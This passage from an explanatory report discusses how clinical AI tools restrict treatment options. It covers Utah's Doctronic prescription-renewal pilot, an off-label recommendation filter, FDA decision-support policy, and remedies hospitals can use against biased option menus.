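A narrow menu also makes a system easier to test. In January 2026 Utah let the company Doctronic use a chatbot to renew prescriptions. The menu covers about 190 common drugs, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), and physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class before the chatbot can work alone. The chatbot can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, renew an addictive one or change a treatment plan.

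If physicians find no serious mistakes in 250 renewals, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%. That rules out frequent mistakes, but a 1.2% rate would still mean 120 serious mistakes in 10,000 renewals. Nobody could run the same check on every treatment an unrestricted chatbot might suggest.

In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state reported no serious safety incidents about three months after the launch. But a clinician still had to authorise every renewal, so the record reflects the clinicians' review as well as the chatbot's performance. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

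### What a safety filter removes

Filters can narrow the menu of a chatbot that has no fixed list. *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion* (Lopez-Martinez, 2024) describes one built at Amazon to catch recommendations to use a drug "off-label", in ways the FDA hasn't approved. The filter finds the drugs and diseases in an answer and looks up each drug's approved uses. If a disease isn't among them, another language model judges whether the answer recommends the drug for it.

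Lopez-Martinez tried the filter on a 2024 model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with 14,300 questions about known off-label uses of 35 products. The filter flagged 15.4% of the answers. In a sample that people checked by hand, about 86% of the flags were correct, and the filter caught about 80% of the off-label recommendations. At those rates, for every 1,000 answers, it would wrongly flag about 22 and miss about 32 off-label recommendations.

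A bigger problem is that off-label treatment is often good treatment. Up to a fifth of prescriptions are off-label. The flagged examples included prescribing citalopram, an antidepressant, for panic disorder, which many doctors do. Lopez-Martinez also explains that companies may never seek approval for a common use, because approval is expensive and a cheap generic drug may not earn the money back. A filter that allows only approved uses can therefore favour newer, patented drugs, even if its designer wanted only to protect patients.

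### Deciding whether to list an option

A menu setter can compare the patients who would gain from an option with those who would get it by mistake:

net value of listing = (patients helped × gain each) − (patients misdirected × loss each)

Suppose a long-acting opioid is the best treatment for 10 of every 1,000 patients with back pain, and each of them gains 0.30 from it on the value scale used earlier. If the drug is on the menu, doctors also prescribe it to 30 patients who would have done better with exercise, and each of them loses 0.30. The net effect of including the drug is 3 − 9 = −6 per 1,000 patients, so the menu is better without it.

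Now suppose doctors can still get the drug by asking a pharmacist. Eight of the 10 patients who need it get it, and so do two who don't need it. The net value is 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8, which is better than either listing the drug or banning it. This is why a restriction should come with a way to get exceptions. The numbers are invented, but a hospital can estimate its own from prescription records and a review of patients' notes.

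### How US device law came to depend on menu width

In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device, and its maker may need FDA's permission to sell it. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software for clinicians. To qualify, the software must provide "recommendations" to a professional who can independently review the basis for them, and it can't analyse medical images or signals from test equipment.

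FDA interpreted this narrowly in 2022. Its guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, excluded software that gives "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" from the exemption. The agency reasoned that clinicians may be more likely to accept a single selected answer without considering other information. A list of options, even a ranked one, could qualify. The menu's width could therefore determine whether a product needed FDA review.

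The number of options was a poor test of whether a menu was good. Software that met the other conditions could avoid device rules if it listed two opioids for back pain, but not if it recommended only exercise.

Critics objected that the rule forced developers to offer artificial choices. The law firm Covington notes that the rule seemed to require a list in every case, even if only one option was appropriate. Penicillin, for example, is the only recommended treatment for syphilis in pregnancy, so a developer could offer a list only by adding worse drugs. *FDA loosens AI oversight* (Lazarus, 2026) describes complaints from developers and clinicians that the resulting tools were less helpful and more confusing.

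The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned FDA in February 2023 to clarify that exempt software could recommend a single diagnosis or treatment pathway, as Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Trade Group Pushes Back* reports. FDA refused in January 2025 and loosened its position a year later, according to National Law Review's *Stranger Things* (2026).

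The old rule may also have kept useful features off the market. Gottlieb (2025), in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, writes that many makers of health-records software left out analytical tools to avoid regulation. Gottlieb ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, but when the article appeared he was a partner in a venture capital firm and a board member of Tempus AI, as Healthcare Dive points out.

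FDA's evidence for the rule was thin. In a letter from the Senate HELP Committee (April 2024), Senator Bill Cassidy asked what evidence of automation bias the agency had reviewed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* notes that FDA still cites only one paper on the subject, from 2004. Better evidence now exists, including the experiment in which wrong suggestions misled radiologists, but it doesn't show that a list protects anyone. In the sepsis experiment, neither a list nor a single recommendation detectably improved physicians' decisions.

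The critics were therefore right that a list is a weak safeguard, but that doesn't make a single answer safe. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji warns that wider use of decision support under the looser policy could increase automation bias and erode clinicians' skills.

### Who decides what is "clinically appropriate"

In January 2026, FDA announced that it would not enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, explain that such software still fails the test for exemption. FDA has only chosen not to enforce the requirements, and could reverse that decision. A hospital should therefore be wary of a vendor who describes a single-answer tool as exempt.

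The FDA didn't define "clinically appropriate", so the developer first judges which options qualify, and it benefits from deciding that only one does. The agency's examples are only a partial guide. Software may give a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", a fairly strict standard. But it may also name a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotic use, even though more than one antibiotic would often be suitable.

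The answer can also depend on how broadly the developer defines an option. In FDA's example about chronic low back pain, "conservative management" could be a patient's only appropriate pathway and still include exercise, talking therapy and several drugs. A vendor that recommended one brand of pain-relief gel would be making a further choice within that pathway. Whenever a vendor recommends only one option, a hospital can ask which alternatives the vendor rejected and why, and have its own clinicians check the reasons.

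FDA also states that the guidance doesn't address labelling requirements for decision support distributed "by or on behalf of" a drug's sponsor, so a drug company's software could meet all the conditions in the guidance and still be subject to other rules. The guidance doesn't settle whether a vendor is acting on a drug maker's behalf when it distributes an alert the drug maker paid for, as with Practice Fusion's pain alert.

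FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August on medical devices that use generative AI. It grades risk by how strongly the software directs an action and how serious a wrong answer could be. This is better than counting options, since a wrong drug dose can do more harm than a wrong referral to an exercise class. But as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains, the FDA paper doesn't settle which software counts as a device, and formal policy could be months or years away. Neither measure accounts for who chose the options or who paid for them.

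### Comparing six remedies

A hospital can't wait for federal policy to settle these questions. It has six main ways to change a menu or the way people use it:

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban payment for options | The vendor's motive | The vendor loses income and may charge more | Sellers pay in another form, or the motive isn't money |
| Independent approval | Who has the final say | Reviewers' time and slower updates | Reviewers lack expertise or see only the screen |
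| Conflict rules for committees | Who votes on the menu | Fewer experts to choose from | Members hide ties or want to protect a budget |
| Contract terms on changes | When and how the menu can change | Negotiation and monitoring | A supplier changes the model without notice |
| Visible route to unlisted options | What users can do despite the menu | Staff time to handle requests | Users don't know what to ask for |
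| Second system with a different menu setter | Which options users see | Another licence and time to compare | Both systems rely on the same guideline |

**A payment ban** is the most direct remedy when a seller has bought a place on the menu. It needs broad wording because companies can replace one source of income with another. After the ban on biased displays, the owners of the airline booking systems charged high fees instead. A hospital's ban should cover commissions, grants and free services from anyone whose product the tool can recommend. A small clinic may lose a free tool as a result, and should weigh that loss against the likely harm from the bias.

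How well **independent approval** works depends on who the reviewers are and what they can see. Practice Fusion's agreement with prosecutors required it for new sponsored alerts. In Utah, five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversee the Doctronic pilot (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it heard about the pilot agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its members asked the state to halt the programme.

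AI specialists can judge whether the chatbot follows its rules, but deciding which drugs are safe to renew without an examination takes medical knowledge. Some doctors aren't neutral, though, because they earn money from visits that the chatbot could replace. A panel with both groups, plus a pharmacist and a patient, would be better than either group alone.

**Conflict rules** can let a committee hear from experts with outside ties without giving them a vote. Medicare requires the committees that set drug lists for its private drug plans to include at least one practising doctor and one practising pharmacist who are independent of both the plan and drug makers. That is a weak requirement, since the other members can outvote those two every time. A hospital could require a majority of members to be independent. It would still need another way to stop a committee from leaving out a treatment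 to save money, because members without outside ties can have that motive too.

**Contract terms** can stop a vendor from changing the menu after the hospital has approved it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is a useful model. Doctronic can't use its special permission for services outside its proposal, and any change to the proposal needs written approval from the office's director. Doctronic must report each month how many renewals the chatbot accepted and refused, and how often physicians agreed. The agreement also bans using patients' data for advertising, and the state can end the agreement at any time.

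But a vendor can report only the changes it knows about, and another company may update the model behind its tool. The FDA has asked for comments on how device makers could use contracts or technical controls to detect and respond to such updates. Until there is a reliable method, a hospital still needs its own monthly tests.

A narrow menu does less harm when users can see how to reach options it doesn't list. Doctronic's menu has no option to lower a dose or stop a drug, but a patient whose prescription isn't eligible for renewal can get a free video visit with a doctor. When a reporter for Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) tried to renew a normally eligible prescription, the chatbot refused, and the reporter lost some time but got help through one of these visits.

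Requests for unlisted options are also useful evidence. If doctors ask for the same unlisted treatment 30 times in a month, the committee should consider listing it. A lack of requests proves little, because doctors may not think of a treatment they don't see on the menu.

**A second system** can suggest options that the user wouldn't have thought of. If each of two systems omits the best treatment in 20% of cases and their omissions are unrelated, both will omit it in only 4% of cases (0.20 × 0.20). If both rely on the same guideline, the figure could be as high as 20%, and their agreement would give doctors false confidence. Consulting a second system takes time, so it makes most sense for serious decisions that can wait, such as whether to operate on a patient's spine.

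### Matching the remedy to the fault

A hospital can choose among these remedies in five steps:

1. **Identify the fault.** Test whether the tool omits a good option, lists it too low, preselects a worse one or fails to open for the right patients.
2. **Look for a good reason.** Estimate the net value of listing the option. If the restriction helps patients overall, keep it and add a visible route around it.
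3. **Deal with the motive.** If the menu setter can give up the interest behind the fault, make that a condition of the contract. If not, give the decision to someone who doesn't share the interest.
4. **Find another source if the vendor refuses.** Add a second system or replace the first.
5. **Repeat the original test.** A signed contract doesn't show that the advice has changed.

The invented hospital's back-pain tool needs several remedies. The vendor can give up the $40 commission it gets from the online spine clinic at the top of the list, so the hospital bans the commission and takes control of the list's order. The vendor may ask for up to $80,000 a year more in licence fees to replace the lost income. That could still be a good deal, because the hospital would know the price and could compare it with the prices of other products.

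Talking therapy is missing from the menu because the tool follows a spine surgeons' guideline, so banning the commission won't bring it back. The hospital's CDS committee compares that guideline with one from a panel without ties and adds the therapy. It also gives votes to a psychologist and a physiotherapist, so that surgeons' preferences have less influence on the next revision.

The exercise class does have a waiting list, but hiding the class also hides the need for more places. The committee restores the class to the menu with the expected waiting time beside it, adds a home exercise programme that patients can start at once, and requires managers to get its approval before removing any option.

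The committee also unticks the spine scan that the risk manager had preselected and lists the warning signs that justify a scan, such as a history of cancer. Doctors can still order the scan with one click.

The drug list can keep just one cheap anti-inflammatory because the alternatives work about equally well. The hospital adds a link for requesting another drug when a patient can't take the listed one.

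The hardest decision is when the tool should open. It currently opens only at a patient's third visit. Opening it earlier might help patients start exercise sooner, or it might lead doctors to ignore it. To find out, the hospital picks half of its clinics at random to open the tool at the first visit, then compares treatment there with the other half after three months.

Finally, the auditors check where doctors now send their patients. If referrals to the online clinic fall after it loses first place, the old order was probably steering some doctors to it. If referrals don't fall, many doctors may have preferred the clinic anyway, and the hospital can leave it on the list.
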